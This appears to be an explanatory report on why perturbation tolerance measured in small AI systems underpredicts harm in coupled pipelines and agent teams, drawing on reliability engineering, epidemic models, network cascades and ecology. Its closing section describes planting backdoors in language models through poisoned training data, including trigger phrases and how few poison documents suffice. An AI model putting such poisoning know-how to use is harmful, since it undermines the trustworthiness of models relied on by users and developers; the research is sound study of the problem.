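# Why perturbation tolerance measured in small systems underpredicts harm in coupled larger ones

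## What does it mean for a small test to underpredict harm?

Robustness testing measures how well an AI system copes when something it relies on is wrong. A tester corrupts an input, a message or some training data by a known amount, records how much worse the output gets, and looks for the point where it stops being acceptable. Most tests involve one model on one task, which makes them inexpensive and easy to repeat. Deployed systems often combine several models and tools, and their builders then use the small test to predict how the whole system will behave. That prediction is sometimes too optimistic, but it can also be too pessimistic, which gets less attention.

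### One wrong document

Suppose an online shop handles refund requests with three models in a row. The first, a retriever, searches the shop's files for documents that seem relevant to a request. The second summarises them. The third reads the summary, decides whether to pay, and sends any refund it approves. The files include an old draft of the refund policy with a limit of $5,000, although the current limit is $500. The retriever fetches this draft along with four sound documents on delivery and returns.

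At this point there is no serious harm, and the draft includes a note that the limit awaits approval. But the summariser condenses five documents into a paragraph and drops the note, so the deciding model receives a single sentence giving the figure without the caveat. It approves a claim for $4,200, which is correct given what it has read, and the payment goes out. If the shop stores the summary for reuse, the next hundred requests start from the same wrong limit.

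*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this path in general terms for agents, meaning language models that choose actions and use tools over several steps. A retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, memory preserves it, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it makes an outside change that restoring a saved checkpoint can't undo. The paper also warns that a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified". In an experiment it cites, researchers planted faults in agents' tools, and the agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. This suggests why no step along the path catches a plausible wrong value such as a refund limit of $5,000.

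A *perturbation* is an accidental or malicious change that makes an input, message, training set or component wrong. The old draft is an example. *Tolerance* is the largest perturbation a system withstands before its output becomes unacceptable. A *component* is any part that can be tested alone, such as a model, a retriever, a tool or an agent. Wang and colleagues take three more terms from the older literature on dependable computing. A *fault* is a possible cause, here the old draft in the files. An *error* is a deviation in the system's state, here the wrong limit in the summary. A *failure* is a breach of what the system was supposed to do, here the payment.

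*Coupling* is the degree to which one component's output changes what another component does. In the shop it is high, because the deciding model receives only the summary. If that model could also look up the limit in a database, the coupling would be lower, even with all three models unchanged. Someone who tests the summariser alone, grading it on general faithfulness to its documents, may reasonably pass a summary that leaves out one note. Whether the omission matters depends on the summary's reader and what other information that reader has.

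### Three senses of scale

A "larger" system may have larger models, more components, or more steps in a run. The shop could replace each model with one ten times the size, add a fraud checker and a translator, or let a dispute run to forty messages instead of two. Any of these can change while the others stay fixed, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Even the number of steps in a run depends on what is counted. Wang and colleagues list several separate measures of a run's length: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), clock time, changes to outside systems, participating agents and sessions. One run they examine had 98 agent actions over 22 minutes, but the damage came from its only two changes to the outside world, a renamed account and a message to the wrong person.

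*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) distinguishes the effect of model size from that of run length. It tested nine models, the open ones ranging from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each link became visible only after it had inspected the one before. Across the open models, reliability per step had a modest positive correlation with model size (0.36 against the logarithm of the parameter count), but a large model could still fail on long chains. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% of the time at sixteen. The tasks were synthetic and the models are well behind those of late 2026, so these success rates are dated, but the finding that size and length have separate effects is more durable.

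A very large model that answers one question is not a coupled system, because it has no other component to pass an error to. Evidence about how well large models tolerate corrupted data is therefore only indirectly relevant to coupled systems. It helps estimate how often one component will fail, but not what neighbouring components will do with the result. A better summariser might detect that the refund policy is a draft, or it might produce a more fluent summary that still gives the wrong limit.

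### The independence prediction

To say that a test underpredicts harm, one needs to know what it predicted. Reliability engineers have a standard calculation for this. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines a series system as one that fails when any one or more of its units fail. If each of *n* units fails with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then each succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, all of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the whole fails with probability

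1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This is the *independence prediction*. When components have different failure rates, the predicted failure rate of the whole system is 1 minus the product of their success rates. With a 1% failure rate per step, a run of 50 steps fails about 39.5% of the time, and a run of 69 or more steps fails more than half the time.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
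|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

If a small test finds a 1% failure rate per step and steps fail independently, a 50-step system should fail in about four runs out of ten. A system that fails at that rate is therefore consistent with the test. The test underpredicts harm only if the larger system produces more harm than independent failures would, or a worse kind of harm than the test could register.

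Any uncertainty in *p* also carries over to the prediction. A component that passes 100 trials without a failure could still, at the 95% confidence level, have a true failure rate of almost 3%, which compounds over 50 steps to about a 78% chance of at least one failure. Some apparent underprediction will therefore result from small samples.

Real components are rarely independent, and dependence can make the whole fail more or less often than independence predicts. If 50 steps all fail on the same 1% of requests, the whole also fails on only 1%, far below the 39.5% expected if the steps failed independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Postman, tests agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks on simulated web services. Its results may show a similar effect. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks singly, which predicts a pass rate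 of about 35% on chains of 20, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Pooled over 19 models, the pass rate was 74.4% against a predicted 41.4%, excluding two families of chains with many cells that no model solved.

Part of that gap reflects real competence, since a model that handles the early tasks tends to handle the later ones in the same simulated world. Part comes from the grading, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, because a chain's grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later work depends on. Passing runs on the 20-task chains made a median of 14 calls, so the agents can hardly have been redoing all 20 tasks, and *n* = 20 overstates the chain's length.

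Pass rates on longer tasks can fall below or above what short tasks predict. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. Its prediction treated a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. On this basis, Qwen3 30B should have passed 33.0% of long tasks but passed 22.2%, and Mistral Nemo should have passed 28.6% of medium tasks but passed 12.1%. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek V3 should have passed about 74.5% of long tasks but passed 84.8%, and Mistral Nemo should have passed about 8% but passed 12.1%. Human time is a poor measure of the number of steps. In the pilot study, some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls.

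Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to persistent errors, because an agent with a wrong hypothesis tends to stick to it. This can only be part of the explanation, because the independence prediction already counts a run as lost at its first failed stage, and nothing that happens afterwards can lower the figure. The figure can be lower if later stages are harder, or if a later stage builds on an early slip that was too small for a short task's grader to catch, such as the dropped note in the refund summary.

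Recovery reduces the harm that errors cause. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about one in ten runs survives 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten do. The rates are invented, but the size of the effect explains why counting errors alone is a poor way to predict failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent error only as a useful null model. It interprets the evidence as showing that runs tend to end up either fine or badly derailed, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

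### Three ways a small test can mislead

**The failure rate is higher than predicted.** A component test usually supplies clean inputs. Inside a system, each component receives whatever the previous one produced, including slightly damaged output that passed its own test. Suppose the last two models in the refund system each fail 1% of the time when tested alone. If their failures were independent, the pair would fail 2.0% of the time. Now suppose that one in ten of the summaries that pass the summariser's test has lost an important qualification, and that the deciding model goes wrong on half of those. The pair then fails about 6.8% of the time, more than three times the prediction, although both component tests were accurate. In some systems the failure rate rises abruptly once coupling passes a threshold, because small faults then grow instead of dying out.

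Backups can also fail together because they share a flaw, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine five fraud-detection agents that all derive from one base model, and a fraud that exploits a pattern this model misreads. If each agent missed 10% of frauds, all five would miss the same one about once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent, but in 10% of cases if they fully shared a blind spot.

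Each failure does more damage in a large coupled system than in a small test. The independence prediction gives the number of failures but not the damage each one does. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". Tested alone, the agent has made one mistake on one chart. In the company, a procurement agent places rush orders for materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions. The agent is equally likely to misread a chart in both settings. The ratio of the damage to the whole system to the damage at the point of the fault is called the *amplification factor*. Researchers define it in several ways, so figures from different studies are seldom directly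 comparable.

**Some failures have no counterpart in a component tested alone.** In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages the grid during a power cut reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation goes down again. Each agent used the word correctly for its own field, so a test of either one would have found nothing to correct. Xing and Lin (2025) make the same point in *Looking Forward* about agents that each behave as intended, and add that some group behaviour appears only at scale, when the system is already running. The invented cases show that the mechanism is coherent, but neither work measures how often it occurs, which would take experiments on working pipelines and teams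 of agents.

### Where the idea comes from

The general problem is older than AI. In 1962, Herbert Simon defined a complex system as one in which a person who knows all the parts and the laws of their interaction may still find it hard to infer how the whole behaves (quoted in Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*).

The sociologist Charles Perrow turned this into a theory of accidents in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes that accident as four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Perrow's theory requires both complex interactions, which let failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, which means there is no room for delay, a fixed sequence, only one way to reach the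 goal and little slack. A dam meets only the second condition, because its failures are easy to understand. Universities are full of unexpected interactions but are not tightly coupled, since someone can usually fill in for an absent teacher.

Perrow held that systems which meet both conditions will sooner or later have such accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. According to the same entry, though, these accidents are rare, ordinary component failures are far more frequent, and the Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger disasters were not accidents of this type. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two risk factors but reject the claim that accidents are inevitable, because designers can loosen the coupling. Air traffic control does this by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that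 a controller has time to correct a mistake. They also point out that accidents can happen when no component has failed.

Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) summarised the machine learning version as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. If the values of one input to a model shift, the weights it gives all the other inputs may shift too. Improving one model in a voting group can make the group worse if its remaining errors overlap more with those of the other models. The paper draws on engineering experience and reports no controlled measurements, but it warns that results at small scale "rarely reflect the reality at full scale". It also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

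Sculley and colleagues worried especially about what they called undeclared consumers. For example, one team writes a model's predictions to a log, and another team feeds that log into its own system without telling anyone. The two systems are now tightly coupled, but the team that owns the model has no reason to include the other system in its tests.

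## Why can coupling turn a tolerable fault into a collapse?

A team whose log feeds someone else's system may know exactly how often its model is wrong without knowing how a wrong prediction affects that system. The error may fade, persist or grow, depending on quantities that tests of a single component seldom measure. Engineers, epidemiologists, physicists and ecologists have each studied a version of this problem. Their models are far simpler than real AI systems, but they give formulas for the level of coupling or the system size at which small faults begin to grow.

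### Gain along a chain and around a loop

Suppose each stage in a chain multiplies any deviation it receives by a fixed number, its *gain*. With a gain of 1.2, a deviation grows to 1.2^10 ≈ 6.2 times its original size over ten stages. With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to 0.8^10, or about 11% of its original size. A tester who allows each stage to change a deviation by up to 25% would pass both kinds of stage.

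Cars on adaptive cruise control, which matches a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, form a chain like this. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, drove seven 2018 car models behind a lead car, fitted equations of motion to each, and concluded that all seven would amplify disturbances down a line. They checked this for one model on the road, with seven identical cars following a leader. A 6 mph disturbance at the front grew to 25 mph, an average gain of about 1.23 per car, at which point the last car's cruise control disengaged.

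The same paper calls a system *plant stable* if it settles down when nothing outside disturbs it, and *string stable* if disturbances shrink on their way to the last car. Plant stability does not guarantee string stability, so a car can be stable by itself and still contribute to a traffic jam.

Gain also depends on how quickly the disturbance repeats. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for gain and simulates cars that follow 0.75 seconds behind one another. The formula gives a gain of about 1.11 when the leader's speed rises and falls every 13 seconds, but only 0.70 when it does so every 6.3 seconds. A tester who tried only the faster cycle would wrongly conclude that the line was safe. With a gap of 3.2 seconds, the gain never exceeds 1, although the road carries fewer cars. The longer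 gap provides the slack that tightly coupled systems lack in Perrow's theory of accidents.

Gunter and colleagues point out that if all the cars are identical, testing one leader and one follower is enough to determine whether a longer line is string stable. So a small test can predict the behaviour of a large system, provided it measures gain at the relevant frequencies.

In a loop, the deviation returns to where it started. If it comes back multiplied by *g* on each pass, the total is

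1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*), for *g* below 1.

A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the original deviation, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and 0.99 by a hundred. At *g* = 1 the sum has no limit. Near that point a short test is almost useless, because a tester could easily mistake endless growth for the safe case. After four passes, the total is 4.5 with *g* = 0.95 and 5.5 with *g* = 1.05, but the first levels off at 20 while the second grows forever.

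Several analyses of AI systems arrive at this formula. *AOI* (2025), which describes a multi-agent system for operations work, assumes that each round shrinks the existing error by a factor α and adds new error ε. The error then settles at no more than ε/(1 − α). *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that replacing one component in a decision-making circuit with another that differs from it by ε changes the result by at most *L*ε/(1 − κ), where *L* is the gain of the surrounding circuit and κ is the loop factor. If *L* is 2 and κ is 0.9, the result can change by up to 20ε. These are upper limits, and both proofs assume a loop factor below 1, which one would want to check in a real system.

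*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn from their own stored results. Let *e* be the agent's error rate when its memory is clean, and κ the rise in that rate if the whole memory were wrong. If the grader that admits results to memory accepts right and wrong ones equally often, the paper's equation for the wrong share of the memory reduces to *e*/(1 − κ). With *e* = 10% and κ = 0.5, 20% of the memory ends up wrong. A grader that rejects more of the wrong results lowers this share. Above a critical value of κ, a mostly correct memory becomes unstable, and the loop drives it towards being entirely wrong. The paper estimated these quantities on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, and the predicted wrong share matched the share found in the agent's memory. The refund shop would have such a loop if its retriever could fetch old summaries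 as evidence for new ones.

### Spread through a network

Agents that read one another's messages form many loops at once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt an epidemic model to this case. They follow one false claim through a team, in rounds. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* currently relies on the claim. An agent that relies on it drops it in the next round with probability δ, through self-correction, checking or forgetting. Each agent that holds the claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*, and 0 otherwise. Then

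*s*ᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ)].

The product is the probability that every attempt to pass on the claim fails, so the square bracket is the probability that at least one succeeds. This assumes that the attempts are independent. While the claim is still rare, all the *s* values are small and their products are negligible, which leaves

*s*ᵢ(next) ≈ (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + β∑ⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ.

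For the whole team, this means multiplying the list of probabilities by the matrix (1 − δ)*I* + β*A* in every round, where *A* is the table of who reads whom and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. After enough rounds, the matrix's largest eigenvalue sets the growth rate. That eigenvalue is 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), where ρ(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. The claim therefore spreads if

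βρ(*A*) > δ.

Epidemiologists usually write this as β/δ > 1/ρ(*A*), a threshold that *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits to Chakrabarti and colleagues. When all *n* agents read one another, ρ(*A*) is simply *n* − 1. Suppose that β is 0.05 and δ is 0.3:

| Agents | ρ(*A*) | βρ(*A*) | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 1.15 |

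A false claim fades by 15% a round in the team of four but initially grows by 15% a round in the team of ten, even though the agents in both teams are equally gullible and equally careful.

Whether the claim spreads here depends on how many others each agent reads, which need not rise with the size of the team. If each agent in a team of 100 reads exactly three others, ρ(*A*) is 3 and the claim fades just as it does in the team of four. Even above the threshold, the claim need not mislead everyone. In the full equation for the team of ten, its spread slows as fewer agents remain to be misled, and it levels off at about 29% of agents, or roughly three at a time.

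The network increases the damage even below the threshold. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) expresses the infections that follow from one case as a sum over all the paths the infection could take. The sum is the loop formula with βρ(*A*)/δ in place of *g*, and it diverges at the threshold. In the team of four, that ratio is 0.5. An isolated agent would hold a false claim for 3.3 rounds on average. In the team, the agents' holding times add up to 6.7 rounds, twice as long.

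The condition is uninformative for a pipeline without loops, because βρ(*A*) is then always 0, even if every stage treats all its input as true. If the stages are numbered so that each one reads only earlier stages, all the non-zero entries of *A* lie on one side of its diagonal, so every eigenvalue is zero. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves more generally that ρ(*A*) is 0 for a directed network without loops, 1 if it has loops that do not overlap, and more than 1 if they do.

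Errors can still travel the whole length of such a pipeline. If each stage passes on an error with probability 0.9, an error in the first of ten stages reaches the last one 0.9^9 ≈ 39% of the time. If the probability is 1, it always does. Errors can also multiply. A planner that misleads each of 20 workers with probability 0.5 misleads ten of them on average, even though ρ(*A*) is zero in this network. The eigenvalue indicates whether an error can sustain itself over many rounds, but a single pass through a pipeline may be enough to cause harm. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) found that strongly directional structure, which permits this kind of temporary amplification, is widespread in real networks from many fields.

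Adding one feedback link to a pipeline raises ρ(*A*) to 1, and the condition becomes β > δ. Teams meet this condition more easily when their agents rarely correct one another, and the values of δ that Xie and colleagues fitted to real teams were close to zero.

### Two networks that need each other

In the epidemic model, any single contact can pass an error from one agent to another. Infrastructure often fails differently, because a part stops working when it loses something it needs. A power station needs a computer to control it, and the computer needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), the preprint of a 2010 *Nature* paper, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other in this way.

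Start with one network whose nodes have random links, *k* per node on average. Remove some nodes at random and let *p* be the fraction that survives. A surviving node works only if it belongs to the *giant component*, the one connected group that contains a sizeable share of the network. Let *w* be the share of all the original nodes that still work. A node has *kw* links to working nodes on average, and with random links the chance that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−*kw*). So

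*w* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kw*)).

Now take two such networks and pair each node in one with a random node in the other, so that neither can work without its partner. A pair needs a link to the working part in both networks, and the equation becomes

*w* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kw*))².

The square makes the collapse abrupt. When *w* is small, the right-hand side for a single network is approximately *pkw*, which can balance a small *w* when *pk* is just above 1. The giant component can therefore shrink smoothly to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. For the pair of networks, the right-hand side is approximately *pk*²*w*², which is much smaller than *w* when *w* is close to zero. Hardly any node in a small working core would have working neighbours in both networks, so the core cannot support itself unless it is large.

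Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the large core vanishes at *p* = 2.4554/*k*, with 1.2564/*k* of the nodes still working just before. (The preprint's abstract gives the first constant as 2.445, but its equations give 2.4554.) With four links per node, a single network keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes are gone, but the dependent pair collapses at 38.6%, when the working share drops from 31% to zero.

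The equations also show how the collapse unfolds. Suppose an accident removes 38% of the nodes. Failures pass back and forth between the networks for a while and then stop, with 37% of the nodes still working. If the accident removes 40%, the working share goes as follows:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 53% | 43% | 39% | 34% | 31% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 11% | 0% |

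A test of one network alone would find the 53% at stage 1. The loss per stage falls from about nine percentage points to about one and a half, stays near that level for several stages, and then climbs to eleven. Someone who saw only the slow middle stages might wrongly expect the losses to stay small.

*Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) explains this plateau by counting how many further failures each failure causes on average. Early in the cascade, both networks are well connected and the number is below 1. As the networks thin out, it rises to about 1, so the losses stay steady. The accumulated damage eventually pushes it above 1, and the rest of both networks quickly collapses.

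Dependence can also reverse which of two designs is more robust. A few highly connected hubs make a single network more robust to random failure, but they make a pair of dependent networks more fragile. Each hub's partner is chosen at random, so it may have few links and fail easily, which makes the hub fail too. An engineer who compared designs one network at a time would therefore choose the one that is more fragile when coupled.

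How far this applies to real systems varies with how their parts depend on each other. The review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations in which only some nodes need a partner. The collapse was abrupt when 80% of nodes needed one and gradual when 10% did. The review also includes a simulation on a map of Italy's power grid, prompted by the 2003 blackout. One failed station cuts off four servers, three more lose contact, and the cascade spreads over more than half the system. The simulation assigns each server to the nearest power station, so it illustrates a cascade but does not reconstruct the blackout.

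Links between networks can help as well as harm. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks* (Hu, Ksherim and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of passengers who may be able to take the train if an airport closes. In the paper's model, such alternative routes add robustness. When every node still needs a partner, adding one of these links per node has the same effect as adding one link per node inside each network. With four links per node inside each network, this raises the critical damage from 39% to 51%, but the collapse remains abrupt.

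The assumption that only the giant component works is also questionable, since a small part of a power grid that is cut off from the rest may still have power if it has its own generator. Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016), in *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, let any connected group of at least a minimum size keep working. When that minimum is two nodes, the decline is gradual and the threshold drops to 1/*k*, as in a single network, but when it is three or more, the collapse is still abrupt.

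A laboratory experiment provides some evidence for the mechanism. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes two superconducting networks separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. As the temperature changed, each network by itself moved gradually between its superconducting and normal states. When heat from one could warm the other, both switched abruptly and together. The review also describes a case in which dependence does no extra harm. If each node depends on the node in the same position in an identical network, a failure in one network produces exactly the same failure in the other, which causes no further damage in the first.

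The refund pipeline does not meet the conditions of this model, because its retriever works without the deciding model. The dependence would be mutual if, for instance, two agents each needed the other's confirmation before acting.

### Interactions at random

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked whether a system of many interacting species should return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. In his model, each of *S* elements would by itself return at a rate of 1. Any element affects any other with probability *C*, and the effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. May found that a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

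σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1. Each element receives about *SC* influences. Since some push it up and others down, they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, gives the same argument in terms of eigenvalues, which fill a disc of radius σ√(*SC*). Self-correction shifts the disc to the left, and the system is stable as long as no part of it extends past zero.

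With σ = 0.3 and *C* = 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.95 for 20 elements and 1.16 for 30. The limit is about 22 elements, so adding ten more of the same kind to the first 20 is enough to destabilise the system. "Unstable" means only that the system moves away from its equilibrium after a small push. It may settle into another acceptable state.

Ecologists objected early on that real food webs are not wired at random. One difference is that effects come in pairs. More rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so each change provokes a response that opposes it. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011), by Stefano Allesina and Si Tang, calculates how this changes the limit. With the same σ and *C* as above, their formulas allow about 168 elements if every pair is of the predator-and-prey kind. If both effects in each pair have the same sign, so that partners either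 help or harm each other, the limit is about 8. These two systems and the random one have the same number of links and the same average link strength, and differ only in how the links are paired.

Thorne drops the assumption of randomness and splits each pair of effects into an imbalance, which is half the sum of the two signed effects, and a reciprocal exchange. If a prey species raises its predator by 0.9 and the predator lowers its prey by 0.7, the imbalance is 0.1. In Thorne's simplest test, the exchange does not affect stability, however strong it is. The system is stable if the largest eigenvalue of the table of imbalances is below the lowest self-correction rate of any element. That eigenvalue can rise as the system grows, and a system that fails the test may still be stable. But the test applies to a specific system with unequal parts, whereas May's condition applies to an average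 over random systems.

Data from real ecosystems do not show the loss of stability with complexity that May predicted. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, analysed 116 food webs and found no association between stability and the number of species, the density of links or the strength of interactions. They then shuffled the data to remove one feature at a time. When they replaced the real mix of many weak links and a few strong ones with a normal distribution, more complex webs were less stable, and complexity explained 64% of the variation in stability. When they removed the correlation between the two interaction strengths in each pair of species, complexity explained 20%. They had no data on how strongly each species limits itself, which is half of May's condition and the main gap in their evidence.

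*Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms* reports a similar result from an experiment on communities assembled from 16 species of marine bacteria in eight environments. Leaving out one species very rarely caused several others to disappear. However, *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* notes that studies have reported both positive and negative links between diversity and stability.

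May suggested that arranging interactions in blocks would help. In his example, a 12-species system with 15% of the possible links was essentially never stable, but the same system divided into three separate blocks of four was stable 35% of the time. However, modularity does not always help. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, found that dividing a system into two modules moderately improved stability when the modules were about equal in size and the average interaction was negative. When the average was positive and the modules were unequal, modularity made the system less stable. Arranging interactions mostly between groups instead of within them was usually much worse for stability.

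Jacquet and colleagues treat May's condition as a baseline for how size would affect stability if structure had no effect, as May did in a later edition of his book. The links in AI systems are not random either, because people design them. A system whose agents counteract one another's errors resembles the predator-and-prey case and may stay stable as it grows, whereas one whose agents reinforce whatever they read could become unstable with very few agents.

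### Unequal parts, changing links and small systems

The simplest versions of these models use identical components, and when components differ, an average can give the wrong prediction. If two agents in the team of four have a correction rate of 0.05 and the other two have a rate of 0.55, the average is still 0.3. With β still at 0.05, a tester who measured only that average would predict that a false claim declines by 15% a round. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives the condition for unequal rates, which replaces the single δ with each agent's own. By that condition the team is above the threshold, and the claim grows by about 2% a round because the two agents with the low rate keep passing it back to each other.

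Most of the models also keep the links fixed, but real agents may stop consulting a source that has misled them, or may all start consulting the same one. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) lets the agents' influence on one another change every round. If λ, the factor by which old errors carry over, is always below 1, the accumulated error still stays below the new error per round divided by 1 − λ. If nothing anchors the agents to information from outside the group, errors accumulate without limit.

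The assumption of independent attempts also fails if the readers share a base model, because they are then prone to common-cause failure.

In small systems, chance also blurs the threshold. In the team of ten, a claim that starts with one agent grows on average, but it has about a 60% chance of dying out early because the agent happens to correct itself before convincing enough others. A tester who plants one false claim in each of three runs therefore has about a one in five chance of seeing all three die out. The formula βρ(*A*) > δ leaves out this randomness. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) shows that in the exact version of the epidemic model, 1/ρ(*A*) is only a lower limit on the true threshold, and that in a finite network the infection always disappears eventually, though this can take a very long time.

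The collapse threshold is similarly blurred in small dependent networks, so a transition that is abrupt in a large network looks gradual in a small one. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the range of damage over which a network may either survive or collapse narrows in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of nodes. If an accident hits each node independently with a probability of 39%, the share of nodes it removes varies by about five percentage points in a network of 100 nodes, but by only half a point in one of 10,000.

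A test can also miss the threshold because the small system never reaches it. If four agents are too few to sustain a false claim, no number of four-agent runs will show it growing. More runs would measure the 15% decline per round more precisely, but they wouldn't distinguish between two possible explanations for it. Agents with β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3 produce this decline, and so do agents with β = 0 and δ = 0.15, which never mislead one another but correct themselves more slowly. In a team of ten, the claim would grow among the first kind of agent and fade among the second.

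## Do larger models tolerate less corrupted training data?

Scale can change the tolerance of a single component as well as that of a network, because developers usually train larger models on more data. *Data poisoning* means placing corrupted examples in a model's training data. An attacker may do this deliberately, but careless selection of data can have a similar effect. Most of the experiments below plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the fault.

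*Pretraining* teaches a language model to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. *Fine-tuning* then uses much smaller sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or use tools. Poisoned data can enter at either stage.

### A share or a number

Suppose a small model withstands 100 poisoned documents in its training data but not 250, and a larger model is trained on 20 times as much data. If tolerance is a fixed share of the data, planting the same behaviour in the larger model should take up to 5,000 documents. If it is a fixed number, 250 should still be enough.

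According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), previous work on pretraining generally assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This assumption seems natural because clean data should dilute the poison. It is also reassuring, because an attacker would have to supply more text as training sets grow.

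Experiments at the time could not have shown that it was wrong. Yiming Zhang and others, who produced the 0.1% figure, trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed share of the text was also a fixed number of documents.

### Early evidence from fine-tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In their first task, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The researchers then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 datasets that the models had not seen, and counted how many the models labelled positive. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled nearly all of them, with an error rate more than double that of the smallest model. Its error rate was so close to the maximum that this test cannot show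 whether the trend continues in the 11-billion-parameter model. Wan and colleagues called the result inverse scaling, which means that performance gets worse as models get larger. Researchers have also looked for inverse scaling with corrupted inputs.

Their second task did not follow this trend. The poison was meant to make the model worse at whatever task it was doing when the name appeared. Inserting the name lowered the smallest model's score by an average of 36.9 points, but the largest model's by only 25.0. It is hard to tell how reliable this difference is, because results varied between training runs. In one set-up the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, although in another it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0.

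The timing of the test also affected the result. In the first task, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 21.4% of the texts after two passes through the training data and 92.8% after ten. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs improved by only about 4.5% over the same period, so someone watching that figure would have thought training was almost finished after two passes.

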